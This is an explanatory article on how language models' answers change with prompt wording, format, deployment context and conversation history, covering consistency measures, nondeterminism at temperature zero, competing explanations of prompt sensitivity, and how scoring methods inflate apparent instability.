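# How Consistent Language Models Are When Their Prompt Context Changes

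## What counts as a change of context, and how consistency is measured

A large language model is a program that receives text and produces a continuation of it. Its context is all the text it receives before it answers, including the user's question, any earlier messages in the conversation, and any instructions the company running the service has added. A model is consistent to the extent that its outputs agree across contexts that should call for the same output. Researchers care about consistency because they test a model in one context, such as an exam, a safety evaluation, or a questionnaire about values, and people then use it in many others. The test result is a guide to those other uses only if the model behaves the same way in them.

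In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical scenarios and asked what care they would seek. Most of them had a chatbot to help. Two participants sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other received the correct advice, to seek emergency care. CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that both had started from the same symptoms: a bad headache, light sensitivity and a stiff neck. It quotes Bean as saying that "very, very small words make very big differences".

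That may be so, but the pair of messages can't prove it, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently on two occasions, and Bean and colleagues don't report repeating either one. They also call the pair an extreme case. The chatbots date from 2024, and OpenAI replied that its current models do much better on health questions. To isolate the effect of the wording, we need to know how a model turns text into an answer, what else can vary in that process, and how to measure the variation.

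### From context to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its context into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates every list. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state.

Inside a layer, components called attention heads move information from some tokens to others, so the hidden state of "headache" can include information from "stiff neck" earlier in the sentence. A second component then transforms each token's hidden state separately. In the models that chatbots use, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. A sentence at the top of the context can therefore alter the hidden states of every token after it, including those in a question whose wording has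 not changed.

At the last layer, the hidden state of the final token settles what comes next. From it the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 of them for Meta's Llama 3.1) and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The program then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the context and runs the whole computation again to get the next one. Lowering the temperature, T, shifts probability toward the highest-scoring tokens, while raising it spreads probability more evenly. At temperature 0, the program always takes the highest-scoring token.

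Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that any change of context, however small, almost certainly changes that final hidden state. A transformer's hidden states vary smoothly with its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For any two different prompts, the parameter settings that produce the same final state are therefore either all settings or a set with zero volume. Finding one setting that gives the prompts different final states rules out the first possibility. Random initialisation then has zero probability of landing in the zero-volume set, and ordinary training does not move a model into it. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none with the same final state.

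A different hidden state need not produce a different answer, though. A small change of context visibly affects the answer when the top tokens have nearly equal scores. Suppose a reply is about to begin with either "Rest" (score 2.1) or "Go" (score 2.0), and no other token has a serious chance. At temperature 1, the odds are about 52 to 48. If a new wording raises the score of "Go" by 0.2, the ranking reverses, and at temperature 0 the first word changes from "Rest" to "Go". Every later word then follows from a different beginning. If the scores had been 6 and 2, the same increase would have changed nothing that a user could see.

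### Four kinds of change

Some changes affect only the form of a prompt, such as its wording, spelling, layout or the order of its multiple-choice options. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives clinical examples such as "five mg" for "5 mg". A formulation is one of several wordings with the same meaning, and prompt sensitivity is how much the output changes when the prompt changes but the task does not. People are also somewhat sensitive to form. In the data of *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), reversing the answer options on a survey question about attention to politics changed the share of people choosing a given answer by about 4.4 percentage points. The same reversal changed an OpenAI model's share by 0.3 points and a Mistral model's by 10.6.

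Prompts that seem to mean the same thing can differ in ways that justify different answers. "The worst headache of my life" and "a terrible headache" are close in everyday speech, but doctors treat the first as a warning sign. Bean and colleagues describe their two messages as semantically similar, which is weaker than equivalent, so some of the difference in advice could have been justified.

The deployment context is the larger task in which a question sits. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of countries (which has the cooler people, for instance) while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no surrounding task. The choice offered was the same each time. They distinguish deployment context from a persona, which is a character the model is told to present, because a request for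 a news article does not tell the model to be somebody else. They also found that the bare question was not a neutral baseline, since the reasoning models wrote in response to it was formal, rather like a school essay, and more hedged than under any of the four tasks.

A designed context is text that someone adds on purpose to shape a model's behaviour or make it more consistent, such as a persona, a set of principles or a few worked examples. It often goes into the system prompt, which is text that the operator of a service places before the user's first message and that the user usually never sees. The same text can be designed context or deployment context, depending on the writer's purpose. For example, "You are helping to write a news article" may describe the job in one product and be a deliberate attempt to get sober answers in another.

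Conversation history is also part of the context. A chat model keeps no memory of its own between messages, so the program resends the earlier turns with each new message, and they affect the answer like any other text. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of their transcripts. In two, the model's early suggestions were right, but it added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. Researchers use the term "drift" for behaviour that moves gradually away from its starting pattern over a conversation.

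### The same prompt, twice

None of these four explains why a model answers an identical prompt in two different ways. Sampling explains most such cases, but answers can still vary at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the batch's size, which depends on how busy the server is, changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. According to tianpan.co's *temperature zero is not determinism* (2026), 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 in the Thinking Machines test produced 80 different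 completions, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. Engineers can remove the effect by keeping the order of addition the same for every batch size.

Many recent models do not offer the setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, notes that it has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7. The practical remedy is to run each task several times. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times unchanged and, in a separate test, under five paraphrases. They score the unchanged runs of a task by (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36, and a 50% success rate gives 0. Across 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, they found that agents able to solve a task often did not solve it on every run.

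Trhlik and colleagues repeated each comparison 20 times per context, which let them set the kinds of variation side by side on one model, Llama-3.3-70B. They tested whether the model's choices between countries differed by more than chance would allow:

| What changed | Tests showing a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording (paraphrase) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
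| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

The threshold for significance was 5 per cent, so the figure for temperature is about what one would expect if temperature had no effect. The figure for paraphrase comes from three tests and is also hard to distinguish from chance. The effect of deployment context can be distinguished from chance, at least for this model and these questions.

### Two measures, worked by hand

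Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two measures for tasks in which a model sorts items into a fixed set of classes. For each item x, take the model's answers under many formulations of the instruction and let p(y|x) be the share that went to class y. With C classes, sensitivity is the normalised entropy of those shares:

sensitivity(x) = −Σ_y p(y|x) ln p(y|x) / ln C

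It is 0 when every formulation gets the same answer and 1 when the answers spread evenly over all the classes. Nobody needs to know the right answer to compute it. The other measure does need correct labels, because it compares two items x and x′ that truly belong to the same class:

consistency(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ_y |p(y|x) − p(y|x′)|

Errica and colleagues call this measure "consistency", but it is narrower than the ordinary sense of the word, so "class consistency" is a less misleading name. It equals 1 when the two items get the same mix of answers and 0 when the mixes do not overlap.

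For example, a model might sort three invented patient questions, all of them true emergencies, into emergency (E), routine appointment (R) or self-care (S), once for each of five wordings of the instruction.

| Question | Answers under five formulations | Shares (E, R, S) | Sensitivity | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | E E E E E | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 5 of 5 |
| B | E E E R R | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.61 | 3 of 5 |
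| C | S S S S S | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 of 5 |

For question B, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673, and dividing by ln 3 = 1.099 gives a sensitivity of 0.61. The average sensitivity over the three questions is 0.20. The class consistency of A and B is 1 − ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6. The other two pairs, A and C and B and C, both score 0, so the average over the three pairs is 0.2. Errica and colleagues' formula also counts each item paired with itself, which always scores 1, raising the average here to 0.47. With hundreds of items, these self-pairs barely change the average.

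Question C is the most worrying because the model gives the same wrong answer under every formulation and still gets a perfect sensitivity score. If all three questions behaved like C, sensitivity would be 0, class consistency would be 1, and accuracy would be 0.

When the temperature is above 0, the sensitivity formula mixes sampling noise with the effect of wording. Suppose a model answers E with probability 0.6 and R with probability 0.4 under every formulation of question B. The wording has no effect, yet over many samples the sensitivity comes to 0.61. Subtracting the average entropy within each formulation, normalised in the same way, would leave only the part due to wording. Errica and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by setting the temperature to 0 and fixing the random seed.

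The study tested four models of the time with 30 formulations written by language models. After cases with sensitivity under 0.05 were excluded, the correlation between the two measures was −0.03, so knowing one is almost no help in predicting the other.

Sensitivity also helped find faults in a prompt. When Llama 3 had to sort questions by the kind of answer they ask for, the ten questions on which its answers varied most were all about dates, such as when the Hindenburg crashed. The dataset files dates under "Number", but the prompt didn't say so. Errica and colleagues added a sentence explaining this, and correct answers to those ten questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. They tested the fix on the same ten questions they had picked for being the worst, so the gain is probably overstated. Still, much of the model's apparent instability came from the prompt's incomplete description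 of the task.

### Agreement and correctness

Real models produce many cases like question C, where the answer is consistently wrong. Bean and colleagues reran their medical study with a language model playing the patient, ten times for each of 30 pairings of scenario and chatbot. In 26 pairings, the simulated patient chose the right course of action either all ten times or never. Overall accuracy was 57.3 per cent, so at least ten pairings must have been wrong every time. Rabanser and colleagues' score is designed to count repeated failure as consistent, so a task that fails in all five runs gets the maximum consistency score of 1.

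The opposite mistake is to count every change of answer as a fault. Another participant in the medical study told a chatbot about severe stomach pains lasting an hour, and it suggested indigestion. According to CNA Lifestyle, the message left out details of the pain's severity, location and frequency that would probably have pointed to gallstones, the correct diagnosis. A model that still suggested indigestion after receiving those details would be consistent but wrong. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read, the opening message contained only part of the relevant information, so this situation is hardly rare in ordinary use.

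One way around the difficulty is to score each version of a question against its own correct answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four close variants that differ in their details as well as their wording. The five best models, tested in 2026, got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeat and every variant, the average fell to 85.8 per cent. That figure reflects both sampling noise and the effect of the variants, but a model can't raise its score by being consistently wrong.

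Opinion questions have no answer key, so the right amount of consistency depends on what the model is for. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* reports that people give consistent answers about 85 per cent of the time when questions about their values are reworded, while eight of the nine models tested did so 100 per cent of the time. For a model meant to stand in for survey respondents, this 15-point difference is an error.

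## Three views of why behaviour changes with the prompt

Suppose a model classifies a patient's message as an emergency under three wordings of its instruction and as routine under two others. Three views could explain this. The prompt view is that the model has no verdict on the message independent of the wording, so a new prompt produces new behaviour. The competence view is that the model can recognise emergencies, but two of the wordings failed to bring out that ability. The selection view is that the wordings gave the model different tasks, such as judging medical risk and booking appointments, and it did each one properly.

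Few researchers hold one view and reject the others outright, and much of the evidence fits more than one. The choice still matters in practice. Someone who accepts the prompt view has to test a model in every kind of prompt it will receive. On the competence view, a better test would be enough, and on the selection view, the first step is to remove any ambiguity about the task from the prompt.

### Behaviour belongs to the prompt

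The first evidence for the prompt view came from four studies published between 2021 and 2024. They tested models that are now several generations old, so their numbers don't show how current systems behave.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested BERT and related models, which fill in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing a text. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, so that "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" have the same answer, a television network. For the 31 relations with a single right answer, they compared a model's answers under every pair of patterns. The most consistent model, BERT-large, gave matching answers in 61.1 per cent of pairs, even though it only had to choose from a list of plausible candidates. It was much more consistent on capital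 cities (92 per cent) than on who owns what (44 per cent). In one case it gave the birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman, as Amsterdam after "was born in", as Madagascar after "is native to", and as Luxembourg in the phrase "a ___-born person".

The researchers also examined the hidden states the models used to fill the blank. These grouped mainly by sentence pattern, and much less by the person or place the sentence was about, as one would expect if the models respond to wording. But in nearly every model, the strength of the grouping had almost no correlation with how consistent the answers were, so this grouping can't be the whole explanation.

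Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the words of each prompt the same and changed only the layout. They wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent formats by varying capital letters, spaces, line breaks, the mark between a label and its text, and the numbering of options. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten formats at random and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest for LLaMA-2-13B was 76. GPT-3.5, tested on a pool of 320 formats, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The typical gap was far smaller than the 76 points that later papers tend to quote.

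The extreme cases are still hard to dismiss. In one task, the model had to sort short passages into four types of stereotype, and removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 per cent. Guessing evenly among the four options would give about 25 per cent, so the colons must have pushed the model toward wrong answers, not just hidden an ability.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, studied how rewording instructions affects comparisons between models. They had GPT-3.5 rephrase the instructions of benchmark tasks and checked the results by hand, leaving around 200 wordings for most tasks. The study covered 39 tasks, 20 models (four of them, from OpenAI, only on a small scale) and about 6.5 million combinations of model, wording and question. On one task, T0pp came first under one wording and ninth under another, but this is an extreme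 case because Mizrahi and colleagues chose the two wordings that disagreed most. Their single-word edits are more informative. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks", in instructions such as "Write a word that excludes the letter…", lowered the average accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points. The same edit raised the accuracy of Flan-T5-XL, a bigger model of the same family, by 46 points.

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary chatbot requests, which, unlike benchmark tasks, have no fixed instruction that a developer can tune. They wrote ten paraphrases of each request and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the tested model's reply against GPT-4 Turbo's own. Llama-2-70B-chat had a win rate of 54.86 per cent with the best wordings and 9.38 per cent with the worst.

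Cao and colleagues calculated that gap by picking the best and worst of eleven wordings separately for each request and then averaging, so its size depends on how many wordings they tried. The gap is 16 points with two wordings per request and grows steadily as the number of wordings rises to eleven. Even a model unaffected by wording would show some gap on this measure if its replies, or the judge's scores, varied by chance.

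The stronger argument for the prompt view is that nobody could tell in advance which wordings would fail. If some wordings were simply clearer, models should agree about which ones. Cao and colleagues found that agreement between all seven models' rankings of the wordings was only 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained a classifier to pick the better of two wordings from a model's hidden states, and it did little better than chance. When they asked the models which of two prompts would help them more, the best result was 59 per cent, even though the choice was between the best wording and the worst. Larger Llama-2 chat models scored higher on average but varied more between wordings, with the standard deviation rising from 13.3 in the smallest model to 15.6 in the largest.

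Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found a similar lack of order across individual questions. In four models from two families, an average of 54 per cent of the variability in results came from the pairing of a particular wording with a particular question. Wordings that helped with some questions hurt with others, and hardly any wording was best or worst throughout. On the prompt view, this means that there is no single answer to how good a model is at a task, because its performance depends on the prompt and the question together.

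Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an internal reason. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two prompts with the same meaning produce at some layer, and let p be the probability of the correct next token. For small differences,

|log p(h₁) − log p(h₀)| ≤ ‖gradient of log p at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The gradient measures how steeply log p changes as the hidden state moves. If a model brought the hidden states of same-meaning prompts closer together from layer to layer, the right-hand side would shrink and the two answers would have to agree. Image classifiers do something like this with pictures of the same kind of object. But in Llama 3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of same-meaning prompts grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70.

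However, a high upper limit on the difference allows a large difference without causing one. Liu and Chu also scaled the image classifier's vectors to equal length before measuring distances, but not the language model's. Vectors that lengthen from layer to layer move apart even if the angle between them stays the same. A better argument for the prompt view is their finding that the template around a question usually influenced the model's output scores more than the question did. Their largest model had about 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

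### A competence beneath the performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge a speaker has, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with a student who passes an exam by cheating, without knowing the subject, and another who knows it but fails out of anxiety. Psychologists allow for both possibilities when they test people. According to the paper, researchers who test language models almost always worry that a model may pass without the competence being tested, and overlook that it may fail despite having it.

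According to the competence view, a test of any ability also makes other demands, such as understanding the instruction and replying in the required form. Rewording a prompt changes those demands but leaves the model's parameters, and so what it has learned, unchanged. Differences in performance between wordings are therefore evidence about the demands, and the test with the fewest demands gives the best estimate of the ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that comparisons with people are often unfair because human participants may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while the model gets only the question.

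Researchers can cut the extra demands by measuring the probabilities a model gives to text. To test whether a model has learned English verb agreement, they can check whether it gives "The keys are on the table" a higher probability than "The keys is on the table", instead of asking it which sentence is grammatical. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that if models have a competence at all, it lies in these probabilities, and that answers to prompts are performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* applies the idea to false-belief tests, which check whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A model that can't produce an answer in the required format may still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

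*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) compared prompted answers and sentence probabilities with the results of a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect some property in a model's hidden states. Scores were lowest for the prompted answers and highest for the probe. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, improved the models' answers but barely changed what the probe could detect. We would expect this on the competence view, which holds that the model already has the knowledge and later training makes it easier to get out. But a probe is also trained, and it may find information that the model never uses when it answers.

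The four older studies also contain some support for this view. BERT-large completed 48.1 per cent of Elazar and colleagues' facts correctly with the standard sentence pattern, but 65.7 per cent with at least one of the patterns. On a task about rhymes, two of Mizrahi and colleagues' models scored 74 per cent with their best wording but averaged 17 and 15 per cent across wordings. On the competence view, 74 per cent is closer to what the models can do, and the average mostly measures how many of the wordings hindered them. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the best score for a developer who will settle on one good prompt, and the average for judging how robust a model is.

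However, taking the best of many attempts is risky, because a model that picks from a limited list of answers, as BERT did, will get more right by chance as the number of attempts grows. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) also raises the question of how much of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring rather than the model.

People make the same argument about values as about abilities. A model's choices between outcomes may vary from prompt to prompt, but some researchers fit a single preference scale to thousands of choices and treat the variation around it as noise.

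The main objection to the competence view is that if every failure counts as a problem of performance, no result could show that a model lacks an ability. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* quotes the linguist Roni Katzir, who rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. When they fail, he writes, "it is their competence that is at fault". Tiredness or a short memory can keep people from showing their knowledge of grammar, but it isn't obvious what would have that effect in a program that runs the same computation every time.

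To answer him, a defender of the view has to say beforehand which demands will interfere, and with which models. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) does this. Young children often fail tests of abilities they have because the tests are hard in some unrelated way, and older children cope better. The paper predicted the same pattern in models and found that extra demands hid the abilities of small models more than those of large ones. If so, the sensitivity of small models, which is much of the evidence for the prompt view, may be a poor guide to large ones. The Llama-2 results don't fit neatly, since the spread between paraphrases didn't shrink with size, though a paraphrase may change a test without making it harder.

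Researchers also disagree about what competence means. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) notes that there is no generally accepted framework for studying it in language models. It proposes that a model is competent at a task if it relies on the properties that matter for the task and is unaffected by the rest. By that definition, a model is less competent if its accuracy depends on a colon in the prompt, regardless of what information a probe can find inside it. Much of the disagreement between the prompt view and the competence view is about whether "competence" refers to the information a model contains or to its reliable use of that information.

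It can be hard to tell which of the two is missing. *EduArt* (2026) tested models on art history with questions from schoolbooks and exams. Models that scored above 94 per cent on multiple choice could fall below 25 per cent when completing a text, and below 10 per cent when finding errors in one. One possible explanation is that the models know the material but fail to show it in the harder formats. Another, which teachers would normally assume for students, is that recognising a right answer takes less knowledge than producing it, so multiple choice overstates what the models know.

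### Context as a choice of task or character

The selection view holds that a prompt works by indicating what kind of text the model is continuing. A model trained to continue text has to infer the kind of text, because a recipe and a court judgment continue differently.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical version of this idea to explain in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave its highest probability to "Polish", although it had not been told that the task was to name nationalities. Xie and colleagues assume that each training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual layout of a short biography, and that the model learns to infer this concept to predict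 the next word. Given a prompt, the model then infers the concept that the examples share.

For a fixed question, a simplified form of their equation is

P(y | c) = Σ_z P(y | z) P(z | c)

Here y is an answer, c is the context, and z is the hidden variable that stands for the task. The context affects only how much weight each task gets, P(z | c), not how well the model does a given task, P(y | z).

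Suppose a model answers correctly with probability 0.95 when it interprets the prompt as the intended task, and with probability 0.05 when it interprets it as a rival task. With one wording, the model picks the intended interpretation with probability 0.9, so its chance of answering correctly is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. With a second wording, that probability is 0.6, and the chance of a correct answer falls to 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59. Accuracy differs by 27 percentage points between the two wordings, even though the model is equally good at the intended task.

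The formula also implies a remedy. Suppose each worked example in the prompt is three times as likely under the intended task as under the rival, so that each one triples the odds in favour of the intended task:

| Examples in the prompt | Clearer wording | Vaguer wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 27 points |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 13 points |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 5 points |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 2 points |

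Xie and colleagues prove a general version of this. After n examples, the weight of a rival task relative to the intended one is proportional to exp(n·r). Here r is the average, over the examples, of the log of the ratio between each example's probability under the rival task and its probability under the intended one. In the table, r is ln(1/3), or about −1.1. If r settles at a negative value, the rival's weight shrinks toward zero as n grows.

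In real models, however, Sclar and colleagues found that extra examples left the effects of formatting largely in place. With five examples in the prompt, LLaMA-2-70B still had a gap of at least 31 points between its best and worst formats on a quarter of the tasks, about the same as with one example. The theory is compatible with this result. Prompts differ from ordinary documents, which don't jump from one person's nationality to the next person's name. Xie and colleagues' proof requires each example to carry more information about the task than this mismatch takes away, and they mention formatting as one source of the mismatch. Every example in Sclar and colleagues' prompts repeated the chosen format, so a misleading format would have misled the model again each time, which may explain why adding examples didn't help much.

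A more basic worry is that the formula can fit nearly any result. In the date questions in the previous section, one added sentence raised accuracy from 51 to 86 per cent. With the success rates above, that corresponds to a rise in the intended task's probability from 0.51 to 0.90. This is plausible, because the model had probably been sorting dates by some other sensible scheme. But suitable weights would reproduce any two scores between 5 and 95 per cent. The formula is testable only if there are few tasks and P(y | z) stays the same across contexts.

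*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie and colleagues with the first strictly Bayesian account and describes successors that relax its assumptions. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports a further objection, which applies to all of these accounts. Suppose a Bayesian reasoner sees a series of coin tosses, where the order carries no information, and puts the chance of heads at 70 per cent. If someone draws the next toss from that prediction and shows it to the reasoner, the new estimate may go up or down, but on average it must stay at 70 per cent. This is called the martingale property, and researchers have found that language models violate it. The objection doesn't rule out a looser selection view, in which a context could change the weights on different tasks without following Bayes' rule.

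The hidden variable can also be a character. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot as a model that continues a script in which one part is a helpful assistant. They compare the model to an improvising actor who works out the part along the way. In their account, many characters are consistent with the conversation at any moment, and each new line rules some out.

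Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model that has only the visible conversation to go on doesn't choose one in advance. It just produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up and has the model generate the final reply several times, it may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues concede that a model could avoid this by writing the object down in hidden notes. Many current models do write out reasoning before they reply.

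Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the model has no true voice behind the parts it plays, and that it is "role-play all the way down". This view resembles the prompt view but leads to different expectations. On the prompt view, any rewording might change behaviour in any way. But a character's traits go together, so a prompt that makes the model ruder should also make it more like rude people in other ways. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants.

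In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to models trained to be assistants. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. This brings the selection view somewhat closer to the competence view, because the Assistant could have stable dispositions. But those dispositions would belong to the character, so the model would no longer show them if a prompt brought out a different one.

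In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues at Gachon University in South Korea try to sort the effects of prompts by kind, using three ideas from linguistics. A frame is the standard by which the model judges something, salience is what the prompt emphasizes, and construal is the kind of problem the model treats the task as. They tested each idea on three small models by changing the instruction while keeping the material the same.

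In the framing test, the models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The frame was an instruction that was either neutral or drew attention to one of these relations. Depending on the model, between 24 and 57 per cent of the examples got different labels under different frames, and the labels usually shifted toward the relation the frame emphasised. Mistral-7B identified 19 per cent of the contradictions under the neutral frame and 45 per cent under the frame that emphasised contradiction.

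Salience had a similar but less even effect when the models checked factual claims against evidence. A prompt that stressed refuting evidence raised the share of false claims that Mistral caught from 11 to 30 per cent, but lowered the share of true claims it confirmed from 71 to 38 per cent. Construal, which is closest to what the selection view is about, had the least effect. Telling a model whether a question required linking two facts or comparing two things either left its combined score for answers and supporting facts unchanged or lowered it slightly.

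The direction of the changes counts against the idea that prompts only affect a model's behaviour at random. But a model told to look for contradictions may report more of them than one given a neutral prompt just because it is following instructions. Kim and colleagues used a limited set of hand-written prompts and acknowledge that they need paraphrases to separate the effect of a frame from the effect of its wording.

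### Where the views part

All three views allow that answers change with the prompt, so another demonstration that they do won't settle much. The views differ over what happens when researchers change something else as well:

| Question | Prompt view | Competence view | Selection view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if the test makes fewer extra demands? | Most differences between wordings remain | Most of them disappear | They disappear where the wordings already suggested the same task |
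| What if the prompt makes the task unmistakable? | Any gain is peculiar to that model and prompt | Every wording approaches the same best score | Wordings converge quickly |
| What do the wrong answers look like? | They follow no pattern that carries over to other prompts | Faults of form, or misunderstood instructions | Good answers to some other question |
| Do choices in one setting predict conduct in another? | Poorly | Well, once the noise has averaged out | Well, if the same character is present in both |
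| What happens inside the model? | Different wordings lead to different processing | The knowledge is present even when the answer is wrong | Prompts for the same task set off the same mechanism |

The row on wrong answers is probably the most useful and the least studied. Most of the experiments above report accuracy, which scores all wrong answers the same. A model that sorts dates under an unexpected but sensible heading gets the same score of zero as one that answers at random.

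Sadrieh found that more than half of the variability came from particular pairings of wording and question, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of each view. If some wordings merely made the test harder or the task less clear, they should tend to hurt performance on every question. The selection view can account for the result if the question helps to determine what the task is, and the competence view can if some questions are harder to understand in certain wordings. Both explanations then need a way to predict which pairings will go wrong. Cao and colleagues could not predict the worst wordings, which suggests that this is difficult, at least for the models of 2024.

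## Does rewording a question change what a model can do?

Rewording a question can change a model's score without changing the substance of its answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* argues that this accounts for much of the reported prompt sensitivity. It covers seven models, the newest being GPT-4.1-mini, on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. The templates varied the instruction, the labels on the answer options and the requested form of reply, but not the question itself. The researchers scored the replies twice, first with the usual automatic rules and then with a language model that judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

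On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the automatic rules ranged from 25 to 90 per cent, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points under the rules and half a point under the judge. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, but twelve scores with so small a standard deviation can't spread that far, so 17 is probably a misprint for 1.7.) Using the judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the template still considerably affected which of those models came out ahead.

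### How scoring makes answers look unstable

Exact-match scoring compares a reply with a stored list of acceptable answers. If the list contains "Paris" and the model writes "The capital is Paris", a strict program counts an error. A template that encourages full sentences will then lower a model's score even if all its answers are correct. Better matching rules avoid this. For competition mathematics, *Flaw or Artifact?* used a program that recognizes when two expressions are equal, and model rankings were as steady with it as with the judge (0.96 in both cases).

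Likelihood scoring, common for multiple-choice tests of open models, doesn't let the model write anything. The program computes how probable the model makes the text of each option aᵢ after the question q, and takes the most probable one as the model's answer:

answer = argmax_i log P(aᵢ | q)

Suppose the model gives the correct option, "speed of movement", a probability of 0.010 and the most probable wrong option 0.004, so it answers correctly. If the correct option had instead been worded "the rate of the motion", and the model gave that clumsier phrase only 0.001, it would answer incorrectly, even though its knowledge of physics would be the same.

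In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) built models to isolate this effect. They trained English models from scratch on 120 billion tokens of text, and Spanish models of the same sizes on a machine translation of it. They also trained a small English model on the English text after it had been translated into Spanish and back, so that it covered the same material in different words. On ARC-Easy, the easier part of the science test, the ordinary English model of that size scored 72.3 per cent and the one trained on back-translated text scored 70.0.

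The proposed remedy, ParaEval, has another language model write up to five paraphrases of every option, right and wrong, and scores each option by its most probable phrasing. With this method, the two English models scored 70.4 and 70.3, and gaps of up to 3.8 points between the English and Spanish models shrank to about half a point or less. The inference that the gaps came mostly from wording rather than knowledge assumes that translated text teaches a model the same facts, but the comparison between the two English models makes it fairly convincing.

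ParaEval did not show that models know much more than their original scores suggest, though. The ordinary English model's score fell on ARC-Easy, and it fell by about three points on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a passage. Some of its earlier correct answers had apparently depended on badly phrased wrong options. Janeiro and colleagues also paraphrased only the correct option, which raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, and they took this as a sign that the models already knew the answers. But that procedure gives the correct option up to six chances and each wrong option only one. Even if the probabilities were random, six chances would raise accuracy on a four-option question from 25 to 67 per cent.

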